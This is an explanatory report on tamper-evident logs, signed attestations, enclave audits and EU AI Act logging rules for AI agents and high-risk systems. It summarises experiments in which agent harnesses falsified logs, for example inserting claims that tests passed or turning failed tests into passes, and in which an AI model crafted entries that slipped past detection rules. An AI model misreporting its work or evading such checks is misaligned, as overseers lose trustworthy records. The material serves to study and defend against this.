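Some people would go further and require a person to approve each email separately. Zhao objects that this may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without much scrutiny, and that an auditor can check an approval for a well-defined batch just as easily.

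The third is completeness, which a log can lack even if its integrity is perfect. Financial auditors have long treated the two separately. ACCA, an accountancy body, summarises an international auditing standard in which occurrence means that recorded transactions took place, and completeness means that the company recorded every transaction it should have. An auditor can test the agent's log in the same way, by tracing its entries to the gateway's log to check whether the emails occurred, and tracing the gateway's deliveries back to the agent's log to check whether the agent left any out.

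A signature authenticates the entries that the agent supplied, and an outside party's copy of the log's latest fingerprint would expose a later attempt to rewrite them. Both checks still pass if the agent never logged an email.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real software in *Hearsay*. They modified a harness, the program that runs an agent and writes its log, so that it falsified its own log in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the harness's hash-chain check. Comparing them with a separate log, which the harness could not write to, revealed all 28 falsehoods.

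Omissions also happen without tampering. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, it rejected replies containing actions that the model had requested, typically because they asked for several actions at once, and it recorded neither the replies nor its refusals. Each log still looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so most firms that wanted to support a claim like this one would have to build the second record themselves.

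Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

Zhao's results hold within a simple model, which assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers are beyond that party's control and accurately record what passes through their systems, and that any approval from a signed-in account was given by the account holder.

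The assumption that agents don't invent actions mainly prevents false contradictions, since an invented email without a grant would look like a breach. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but software can do so by mistake. People also falsify records, and *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues doing this. The paper also relies on Zhao's proof for a broader point, that checking only the record of a decision will give the same result for a true record and a false one in the same form.

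The second log still worked well when Dai and colleagues dropped the assumption and tested invented entries. In one test, they fixed the detection rules in advance and altered 66 logs by removing, changing or adding something. Comparing the logs with the outside record exposed 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

An independent record can also be accurate but misleading. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw the result. The outside log of messages to the model recorded the false result. Only a separate log of the programs that had run showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, the firm's gateway can record that an email left and which file it carried, but not whether the agent misled the person who approved it.

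Whether a log is independent depends on who is being audited. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, so logs kept by the firm's IT and identity teams count as independent. That suits an internal audit. For a regulator investigating the whole firm, one company would control all three logs, so the regulator would want a record from outside it. Dai and colleagues found such a record for their experiments. The model's supplier had kept copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the outside log exactly. For emails, the obvious equivalent is the log on the recipient's mail server.

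The three conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a firm that met them all might still fail to support its claim. Nobody has tried the procedure on a real firm. "We did not test the method," the chapter states. Zhao outlines a test in which researchers would plant known breaches in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, re-sign a shortened log, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable". The experiments in *Hearsay* come closest to this, but they cover coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the products that ask for confirmation, every request was answered in advance. They don't test whether an auditor can verify human approval.

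### What the approver understood

Even a complete set of matching logs would not show what the person who approved tx-19 understood or who is legally responsible for the email. Comparing logs also cannot show whether some policies were followed, such as a rule that emails must not disclose identifying information, because someone has to read the email and judge it.

The lack of evidence that the approver understood the email is the most serious of these gaps, because a firm that promises human approval is usually promising human judgement. The log of a Tesla driver's hands on the wheel had the same gap. Better records could narrow it, but mainly by showing when an approver hadn't read a request. If the authorisation server also logged when it displayed each request, an approval two seconds after a 40-page attachment appeared would be good evidence that the approver hadn't read it at that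 point, although they might have read it earlier. An approval after ten minutes would prove very little, since the approver might have spent the time doing something else.

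## Tamper-evident logs and signed attestations

In Zhao's example, the agent's log passed every check for tampering even though one email was missing from it. Engineers developed such checks long before AI agents existed, and several 2026 proposals apply them to records of what agents did and who approved it.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a whole AI model. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Someone who wrote down a file's digest last year can therefore check whether the file has changed by hashing it again.

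The hash function works on exact characters, so if one program writes a time as "17:02" and another writes "5:02 pm", the digests differ. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, therefore requires a fixed format for every entry before hashing. Otherwise two honest companies could hash the same event and appear to disagree about it.

A hash chain uses this function to protect a log. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its text and that stored value. If *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together, the hash of entry *i* is

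*h*ᵢ = *H*(textᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the AI company from the first section kept such a log on its launch day, and the deputy with no authority over releases approved the model. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:10, division head's account opens the test report | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 16:30, deputy's account approves the release | a41c | 7be2 |
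| 3 | 16:45, engineering lead's account builds the release | 7be2 | 19d0 |
| 4 | 17:02, release job starts | 19d0 | c358 |

Months later, someone with access to the server changes "deputy's" to "division head's" in entry 2, which makes an invalid approval look valid. A program checks the chain by recomputing each hash in order. The location of the first mismatch depends on how much else that person changed.

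| What the editor has changed so far | First entry to fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | 2 | The new text hashes to 52f9, but the entry stores 7be2 |
| Also entry 2's own hash, to 52f9 | 3 | Entry 3 still stores 7be2 as the previous hash |
| Also the previous hash in entry 3, to 52f9 | 3 | Entry 3 now hashes to e07a, but it stores 19d0 |
| Also entry 3's own hash, to e07a | 4 | Entry 4 still stores 19d0 as the previous hash |
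| Also both hashes in entry 4 | None | The chain is consistent and ends in 8d16 instead of c358 |

An editor who changes one entry has to recompute every later one, but a computer does this very quickly even for a long log. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still pass verification without any changes.

Digital signatures can expose some tampering. A signer has a private key, which only they should hold, and a public key that anyone can use to check their signatures. If the company signs each hash, a hacker without the private key can't produce valid signatures for a rewritten chain. But the company has the key, so it can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

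### Checkpoints held by an outside party

A complete rewrite leaves no trace in the log, but it can be detected if somebody else has a copy of the old final hash, c358.

A checkpoint is a log's latest hash at a particular time, kept by a party outside the log owner's control. If the company had sent c358 to its outside auditor on the evening of the launch, the auditor could later recompute the chain, get 8d16 and know that somebody had changed the log. To avoid detection, whoever changed the log would have to find a false history that still ended in c358, which would be easy with a four-character hash but practically impossible with a 64-character one. The auditor doesn't need to see any log entries when the checkpoint is sent, so the company can send it without disclosing anything confidential.

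Zhao's imaginary firm had given no outside party a checkpoint for its agent's log, so anyone who controlled the log and its signing key could have rewritten all of March's entries before the auditor arrived.

A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. If the company sends one every evening, it can still rewrite the 16:30 approval at 18:00. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, notes that more frequent checkpoints shorten this period but don't eliminate it. The paper also assumes that an intruder may take over the computer that writes the log. Earlier checkpoints then still protect the old entries, but nothing guarantees that new ones are true.

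The outside party can be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and no single company can edit. Sending one checkpoint for every 100 events cost them $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think the blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. A company that already has an auditor may find a timestamping service cheaper and simpler.

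The time on a checkpoint shows that an entry existed by then, but the event it records could have happened days before. Brömme also points out that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and send the hash of a harmless substitute.

Nobody can recover a log from its hash, so the company also has to keep the log. If it loses the log, the auditor has a 64-character hash that proves only that the company had committed to some data by that date. Even that can be useful. The confirmation that Tesla had received the crash snapshot did not contain the data, but it left Tesla unable to maintain its claim that the car had never sent the snapshot.

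### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that a particular entry is in a log. To check entry 2 against the checkpoint, the auditor needs data from every later entry, which could mean a million values for a busy AI agent. A Merkle tree, another arrangement of hashes, reduces this to about 20 values.

The software first hashes each entry separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the tree is

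*A* = *H*(entry 1), *B* = *H*(entry 2), *C* = *H*(entry 3), *D* = *H*(entry 4)

*L* = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*), *R* = *H*(*C* ‖ *D*)

root = *H*(*L* ‖ *R*).

The company gives the root to an outside party as the checkpoint. To prove later that entry 2 was in the log, it gives the auditor entry 2, *A* and *R*. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get *B*, combines it with *A* to get *L*, combines that with *R*, and compares the result with the root. *A* and *R* together are called an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries would need three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes in SHA-256.

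The auditor sees only the entry in question. This could help with the privacy problem in the ChatGPT lawsuits. A company could produce one reviewer's note and prove that it belonged to a log with a checkpoint from that month, without revealing notes about anyone else. The parties would still argue about missing context.

Signing and checking these records takes little computing time. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, a paper on records of automated policy decisions, Beshane (2026) built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro computer. Checking one inclusion proof took about four millionths of a second.

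When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Beshane's software copies the last one to complete the pair. A three-entry log therefore has the same root as the same log with its last entry repeated. To distinguish them, the software signs the number of entries along with the root and checks every proof against that number.

An inclusion proof can't rule out that the log's owner has a second version. The company could keep two trees, one in which the deputy approved the release and one in which the division head did, and show each to a different auditor. Both auditors would find every proof valid. They would discover the fork only by comparing roots or by checking that a later root extends the earlier one.

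Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for this kind of log. It covers TLS certificates, which help a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Brömme describes it as a Merkle-tree log that anyone can audit, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. According to Beshane, its standard also specifies signed roots and ways to check that they are consistent.

An AI company's approval log would be harder to monitor because most of it would be confidential, so fewer outsiders would have root hashes to compare. Beshane's system has no outside witness yet, and the paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key could fork the log or leave records out before signing.

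### What a signed attestation contains

Software companies often write attestations in the in-toto format, which other programs can read and check automatically. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose extending the format to work done by AI agents. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases and therefore has a commercial interest in the idea.

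In their main example, a developer called Ada and a coding agent add a limit on how many requests an online ordering service accepts. Ada saves the change as a commit, a recorded version of the code. The attestation about the commit has these parts.

| Part | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The web address of the commit | Identifies what the statement is about |
| Digest | The commit's hash | Ties the statement to that exact version |
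| Predicate type | A link to JFrog's definition of this kind of evidence | Tells the checking software which claims to expect |
| Predicate | The agent, the AI model, hashes of three session logs, the owner, the reviewer, the times and the result | Makes the claims |
| Signer | A program that monitors the agent and signs the whole statement | Takes responsibility for the statement |

The signature, which is in an envelope around the statement, identifies the signer. The statement's "created by" field doesn't, because anyone could type a name there. The auditor must get the signer's public key from a separate, trusted source, because a forger could attach their own key along with their own signature. Beshane's checking software never relies on a key stored beside the signature.

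The signer in this example is a program, so Ada has attested to nothing. The predicate lists her as the reviewer, but that is the program's claim about her, much like the log entry in Zhao's example that recorded only a click under the user's account. Ada is also listed as the owner of the change, so its only reviewer was the person who made it. Software that checks only whether the reviewer field is filled in would accept this attestation.

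Kainan and Hershman say that a valid signature shows only that a known signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since, not that the statement is true or complete. Even this assumes that nobody has stolen the signer's key.

One of the paper's example session logs shows how a signed record can contain a false claim. The agent writes the new code to a file and reports that it has added the limit, but the hash recorded for the finished file, which begins e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The hash is almost certainly a placeholder, since the paper says its examples don't come from a real deployment. If a real log contained the same entry, the signature would still be valid, and an auditor would learn that the file was empty only by looking at the hash.

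The attestation includes a hash of each session log, so nobody can replace a log undetected, but the hash can't prevent deletion. Kainan and Hershman consider it an advantage that the signed summary survives if the company has to delete a log for privacy reasons. That is true, but nobody could then check the summary against the log.

Signed receipts make deletion easier to detect. Beshane's system gives whoever asked for a decision a signed receipt with the record's number and hash. A customer who keeps the receipt can demand the matching record later. If the operator can't produce it, the operator's own signature on the receipt shows that the record was made.

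### Hardware attestation

The signers described so far depend on software that the operator could modify. With hardware attestation, a computer chip produces the signature. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The chip hashes the code it loads, which engineers call measuring it, and signs the result with a key that nobody should be able to extract.

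Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using enclaves to test AI models when the developer won't share the model and the auditor won't share the test questions. The procedure works as follows:

1. An enclave starts from published software, and the chip signs a measurement of that software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
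3. The enclave hashes all three, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the three hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

Users could later send their requests to a second enclave, which would refuse to run a model whose hash didn't match the audited model's. This would solve one of the problems with the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, since readers would know which version the developer had tested. If the public log dated its entries reliably, they would also know whether the test came before the release.

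Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype worked, but the enclave produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor outside an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor, without the added cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

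Because of memory limits, the test used a compressed copy of the model. The copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, but the two setups also differed in how much text the model could process at once. The chip can prove that a developer made the compressed copy from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A safety result for the copy could therefore be misleading about the model that users get.

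The parties must also trust the chip's maker, in this case Amazon. The paper cites several known attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on chips from different makers so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But each extra chip would also hold the secret model and questions, so breaking any one chip would expose both.

A chip can attest that a test ran, but not that the test was good. A signed result by itself also does not show how many times the developer ran the test. An operator that could block an enclave's connection to the public log might run the audit ten times and publish only the best score. Requiring every audit to start with a public notice would make this much harder.

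### A sealed log with false entries

Dai and colleagues produced their 28 false logs using aider, an open-source coding assistant. They altered the function that copies the model's replies into aider's log so that it either skipped the first reply or added a closing paragraph with the claim that all the tests had passed.

The hash chain did not detect any of the falsehoods because each was introduced before the records were hashed. Sending a checkpoint to an outside party at the end of each run would not have revealed them either.

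Separate software wrote the second log, which the paper calls a ledger, at two points that a harness can't avoid. One program sat between aider and the AI model and copied every request and reply. Another recorded each program that ran and each file that changed. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest hash. The researchers then checked each record against the other. The comparison caught all 28 falsehoods and flagged none of the 28 ordinary aider logs from the same set of tasks.

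Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful reading could replace the second log. They altered one item in each of 115 logs from five harnesses and asked AI models and people whether each log had been changed.

| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Unaltered logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
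| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged logs indiscriminately. An auditor who relied on any of these readers would miss many false logs or accuse many honest operators.

Comparison with the ledger caught 109 alterations in another 115 altered logs, from runs with a different AI model. With the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the output of a run's last command never goes back to the model and so never reaches that part of the ledger. After they added exceptions for this and similar cases, it flagged one. They wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the logs, so the lower figure is biased in the method's favor. The later test is better evidence because it used fixed rules and produced no false alarms on 84 logs.

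They also gave an AI model the detection rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape them. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but the rules accepted all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because the ledger already had a record of that sentence. A one-line change to the rules stopped this trick in a second round, but it also caused them to flag 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

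In the first version of the 28-run test, aider had database credentials that would have let it add entries to the ledger, though it never tried. The researchers repeated the test with aider isolated from the ledger and got the same results. Readers still have to trust the operator that holds the ledger, because the operator could rewrite all of it unless somebody else, such as the model's supplier, had a copy.

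Hardware attestation would have caught the modified aider, because the altered code would have given a different measurement. It would have missed the lost replies in SWE-agent, because nobody had modified that software.

### Gates that refuse changes without a valid record

A company can check these records before a release instead of years afterwards. Kainan and Hershman describe a release gate, a program that determines whether finished code can go live. The gate fetches the attestation for the commit being released and confirms that an authorised signer signed it, that its subject matches the commit, and that every session log still matches its hash. It then applies the company's rules, such as a requirement to name a reviewer. If the attestation is missing or fails any check, the gate blocks the release.

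A software gate that blocks a release until someone produces a signed record makes that record a condition of release as well as evidence of approval. Without a gate, a division head's spoken approval on launch day could be valid if company policy required nothing in writing. With a gate, the release could not go ahead on her word alone. But the software can only block the release, and the policy still decides what counts as approval. If engineers bypassed the gate in an emergency, people could still argue about whether her spoken approval was enough, so a sensible policy would say explicitly that it was not.

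A gate also makes a missing record much stronger evidence that no approval took place. If 99.9% of real approvals leave a record, an auditor who was 90% confident that an approval took place should be only about 1% confident after a thorough search finds no record. The auditor would then want to know how the release got past the gate.

However, the records may become weaker evidence of careful review. An engineer who can't ship a model until a form is complete has a strong incentive to complete it, whether or not anyone has read the test results. Ada's attestation, in which she is both owner and reviewer, would pass a gate that only required a name. A gate is therefore likely to result in fewer undocumented approvals but more that are recorded without a real review.

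Small settings can also make a gate ineffective. GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so Kainan and Hershman insist that a missing attestation must make the check fail outright. Anyone who can edit the gate's rules can change what counts as a valid record, so the company also needs a trustworthy record of those edits.

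Gates suit approvals, where delay is usually the safer mistake, but they would be a bad idea for emergency stops. An operator who sees an AI agent deleting files should be able to shut it down at once, even if the logging system has failed, and write the record afterwards.

A similar rule can apply to each decision an AI system makes. Many systems return a decision before writing the record, so a crash in between loses the record of something that has already happened. Beshane's software can instead hold back the decision until the record is on disk, and it stops altogether if the write fails. At the settings Beshane used for the main results, this raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. Nobody approving a model release would notice the delay, and an agent sending emails could probably tolerate it, but a service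 that screens every message from millions of users would need a different design. The rule covers only decisions that go through the software, so an agent with another route could act without leaving a record.

### Measured systems and untested designs

The five proposals from 2026 differ greatly in how much testing they have had.

| Proposal | What the researchers measured | Main gap in the testing |
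|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Detection of 28 falsehoods written during runs and about 350 alterations made afterwards | Human approvals and long tasks |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Speed, storage, cost and detection of four kinds of tampering | Events that never reach the log |
| Beshane | Speed, recovery after a restart and the cost of saving records first | Use on more than one machine, and outside witnesses |
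| Kainan and Hershman | Nothing | The whole system |
| Brömme | Nothing | The whole system |

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork they tried, with no false alarms. The mathematics of hashing nearly guarantees this, so the result mainly shows that they wrote the software correctly. Their overhead measurements are more informative. The system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, although most of the testing used artificial workloads. Structured entries also made the log much easier to search. When they looked for decisions made under an agent's safety rules, every result from a structured search was relevant, compared with about 1 in 77 from an ordinary text search. They state that the system does not try to capture every event.

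Beshane's paper replaces an earlier one on the same system. The released software did not reproduce the earlier paper's performance claims, and that paper also included a "dummy" cryptographic proof, which Beshane removed. The new paper makes narrower claims and states that a signed record doesn't prove that the AI model or the policy software ran as described.

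## The EU AI Act: two-person verification and the log that shows it

Most of the logging designs described above are voluntary, but the EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and medical devices. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

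Remote biometric identification is a useful example because the EU AI Act covers the human check in one article and the record of that check in another. These systems recognise people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, so the Act requires people to check each match before anyone acts on it.

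### The verification and its record

Article 14(5) requires safeguards to ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A check by one person, or by two people after an arrest based on the match, does not meet this requirement.

The word "separately" matters. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10. If they work independently, both will confirm only 1 false match in 100. If the second officer sees the first officer's answer and goes along with it half the time, both will confirm 5.5 in 100.

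Article 12(3) covers the record. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, lists what the system must at least be able to log:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5)

The log entry is evidence of the verification, but nothing in Article 14(5) makes it part of the verification. If two qualified officers check a match properly and the software fails to save their names, they have still verified it. The law does, however, require systems to be able to make the entry.

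The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could cover many searches. An auditor who finds only one officer's name in a log has to check whether such a law applies before treating the log as evidence of a breach.

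Article 12(3)(d), the logging rule, has no matching exception. If national law exempts a police force from the two-person rule in Article 14(5), it is unclear whether the system must still record the one officer who checked a match, because the logging rule refers to verification under that article. Recording the name anyway would take little effort and would avoid the dispute.

### Four situations

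Suppose that after a robbery, detectives search a database using a still from a shop's security camera. The system returns a match, they arrest the man it identifies, and no exception applies.

| What happened before the arrest | Two-person rule, Article 14(5) | Logging rule, Article 12(3)(d) | Names in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers verified the match, and the log names them | Met | Met | Two |
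| Two officers verified the match, but the log doesn't name them | Met | Breached if the system could not record them | None |
| The log names two officers, but one of them never checked the match | Breached | Met in form, with a false entry | Two |
| Nobody verified the match, and the log names nobody | Breached | Breached only if the system could not record verifiers | None |

The logging rule mainly concerns what the system can do. If the system had a working field for verifiers but the officers did their check on a printed photograph, the provider has probably complied. The police force is then more likely to be at fault, since Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If nobody did the check, a blank field is accurate.

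As with Zhao's two versions of March, someone with only the log cannot tell the first situation from the third, or the second from the fourth.

Other records might help, such as an image server log that shows whether the second officer's account ever opened the photographs, or a duty roster that shows she was on leave that day. When the names are missing, it again matters how often officers record their checks. A blank field is only weak evidence of a missed check if officers often check matches on paper.

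In a more honest version of the third situation, only one officer checks the match, and the log accurately names one officer. The police force has met the logging rule, but the log is good evidence that it broke the two-person verification rule. A force that keeps accurate logs will therefore sometimes prove its own breaches, much as OpenAI's reviewers created the evidence that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want to see.

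A log can accurately name both officers and still omit most of what Article 14(5) requires. The minimum list has no entry for the time of each verification, so the log may not show that it came before the arrest. The list also leaves out each officer's verdict and whether the second officer could see the first one's. Evidence of competence and training would have to come from personnel files. A provider could add the times and verdicts at little cost, and a police force buying such a system should ask for them.

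### Logging and retention for other high-risk systems

Article 12(1) requires every high-risk system to allow automatic recording of events over its lifetime. Under Article 12(2), the log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. According to Recital 71, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, traceability also helps in verifying compliance. Providers have a separate duty to report serious incidents, covered below with Cruise.

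Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each party is responsible only for logs under its control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

Compliance software can easily check part of this. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, compares a company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum. It also flags logging that is manual or covers only a sample of events. But to find out whether the company actually keeps its logs for the stated period, the software would need to look for old logs.

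If the man in the example comes to trial a year after his arrest, a police force that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum may have no record left of who verified the match. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose probably means the force should keep its logs longer.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

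The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. For AI in regulated products, however, the European Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including logging and oversight, if the sector's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply. The Act applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

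A police force could therefore buy a face-recognition system in November 2027 and lawfully use it until August 2030 without the log of verifiers. A sports stadium that bought one on the same day might never need the log. Until these dates pass, there may be no log because no rule required one, so an auditor should find out when the first unit of that model went on sale before treating a missing log as a breach.

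### The unfinished logging standards

The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards matter because Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and providers have to work out for themselves what that means. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

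ISO/IEC 24970 is an international technical standard for logging in AI systems. The European standards body CEN refers to it in prEN 18229-1, which links logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was final, as the international text had reached its final-draft stage and the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

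Later listings of the international standard differ on its status. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, lists ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests a finished text, alongside a European version still in final draft. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, only six months before the first duties apply. Companies cannot rely on it for a presumption of compliance until the EU cites it.

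The published sample of CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". Under that definition, a face-recognition system could log that a second verification had not arrived ten minutes after a match. That entry would separate the second and fourth situations in the table much better than a blank field, because an auditor would not have to infer that the verification was missing.

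The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is much broader than the meaning used so far, protection against alteration. A customer should therefore ask which meaning a supplier intends when it advertises a log with integrity.

In the draft, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority could verify both without learning whether anyone had supervised the system. The draft does have a clause on the people who review biometric matches. For irreversible harm, it also requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause.

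The international draft provides for some recording of supervision in general. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and interventions by users or operators. An officer who agrees with a match may not count as having intervened, so a log built around interventions could record every rejection and omit the approvals that led to arrests. Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN (2026) opened for public comment until 7 October 2026.

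### Whether a system log shows oversight

The two-person rule and the log of verifiers apply only to remote biometric identification. If a recruiter uses a high-risk hiring tool to rank 500 applicants and rejects the bottom 400, the log could contain every application, score and software version without showing whether the recruiter read any of the rejected applications.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that such a log does not satisfy Article 12. Current logs mostly record what the system did: inputs, outputs, times, calls to other software, model versions and errors. But many serious failures come from how people and the system work together, as when nobody is sure who is responsible, or a person is supposed to review a decision and doesn't. A log limited to system events leaves out these failures, an omission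 the paper calls the "interaction-trace gap".

The paper proposes a minimum set of extra entries. The examples in the second column are illustrations for the hiring tool.

| Proposed entry | What it could record for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The tool's ranking passes to the recruiter for a decision |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The company describes the tool as advisory, but the recruiter follows it every time |
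| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter had to review the rejections, and did or did not |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter noticed that the tool had misread a CV and corrected it |
| Grounding signals | The recruiter opened the explanation of the score before relying on it |
| Final decision ownership | The named recruiter made the rejection |

These entries would help an investigator, but it is doubtful that Article 12 already requires them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. It relies on Article 14, the oversight rule, because a record that nobody can connect to a particular decision can't show that anyone was able to supervise that decision. A better record would still be only one piece of evidence, and having it would not fulfil the oversight duty.

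The wording of Article 12 favours the cautious reading. Lawmakers required logs to name the verifiers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests they did not think the general rule already required those names. The best counterargument is that the general rule requires logging events relevant to the deployer's monitoring, and a skipped review is surely relevant to that. Regulators could settle the question in guidance, and the Commission has to publish guidelines on these articles.

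The general oversight duty also differs in kind from the two-person rule. In the draft provisions quoted in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Article 14(4) covers what supervisors must be able to do, such as interpret the output, override it or stop the system. It doesn't require them to override anything, so a log with no overrides could come from a careful recruiter with an excellent tool or from one who never checked the output.

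The number of overrides can sometimes help show whether anyone was reviewing the tool's work. If another source, such as a separate audit, shows that the tool misjudges 5% of applicants, it made about 25 mistakes among the 500. A recruiter who caught half of them would have overridden the tool about 12 times. If the system logs overrides reliably, a log with none would then be strong evidence that nobody was reviewing the tool's work.

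The evidence for the ICML paper's proposal is thin. The paper compares the proposed entries with existing schemes for governing AI agents and applies them to two cases, but does not measure whether they help investigators reach better conclusions. One case is a made-up hiring process. The other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The case illustrates confusion over who answers for a chatbot's statements, but the passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so an ordinary record of the system's output was enough to prove what it had told him.

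The proposed entries could also be false, as in the third situation in the table. A recruiter can click through an oversight checkpoint without reading anything, and the log will record a completed review.

Recording more also creates privacy risks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the logs of AI agents may omit who authorised an action, but it rejects keeping everything, because detailed logs expose workers' and users' data to people who do not need to see it. It recommends limits on access and purpose, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. For the hiring tool, the company could record that a recruiter opened a file before rejecting the applicant without tracking every mouse movement.

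### What silence costs a manufacturer

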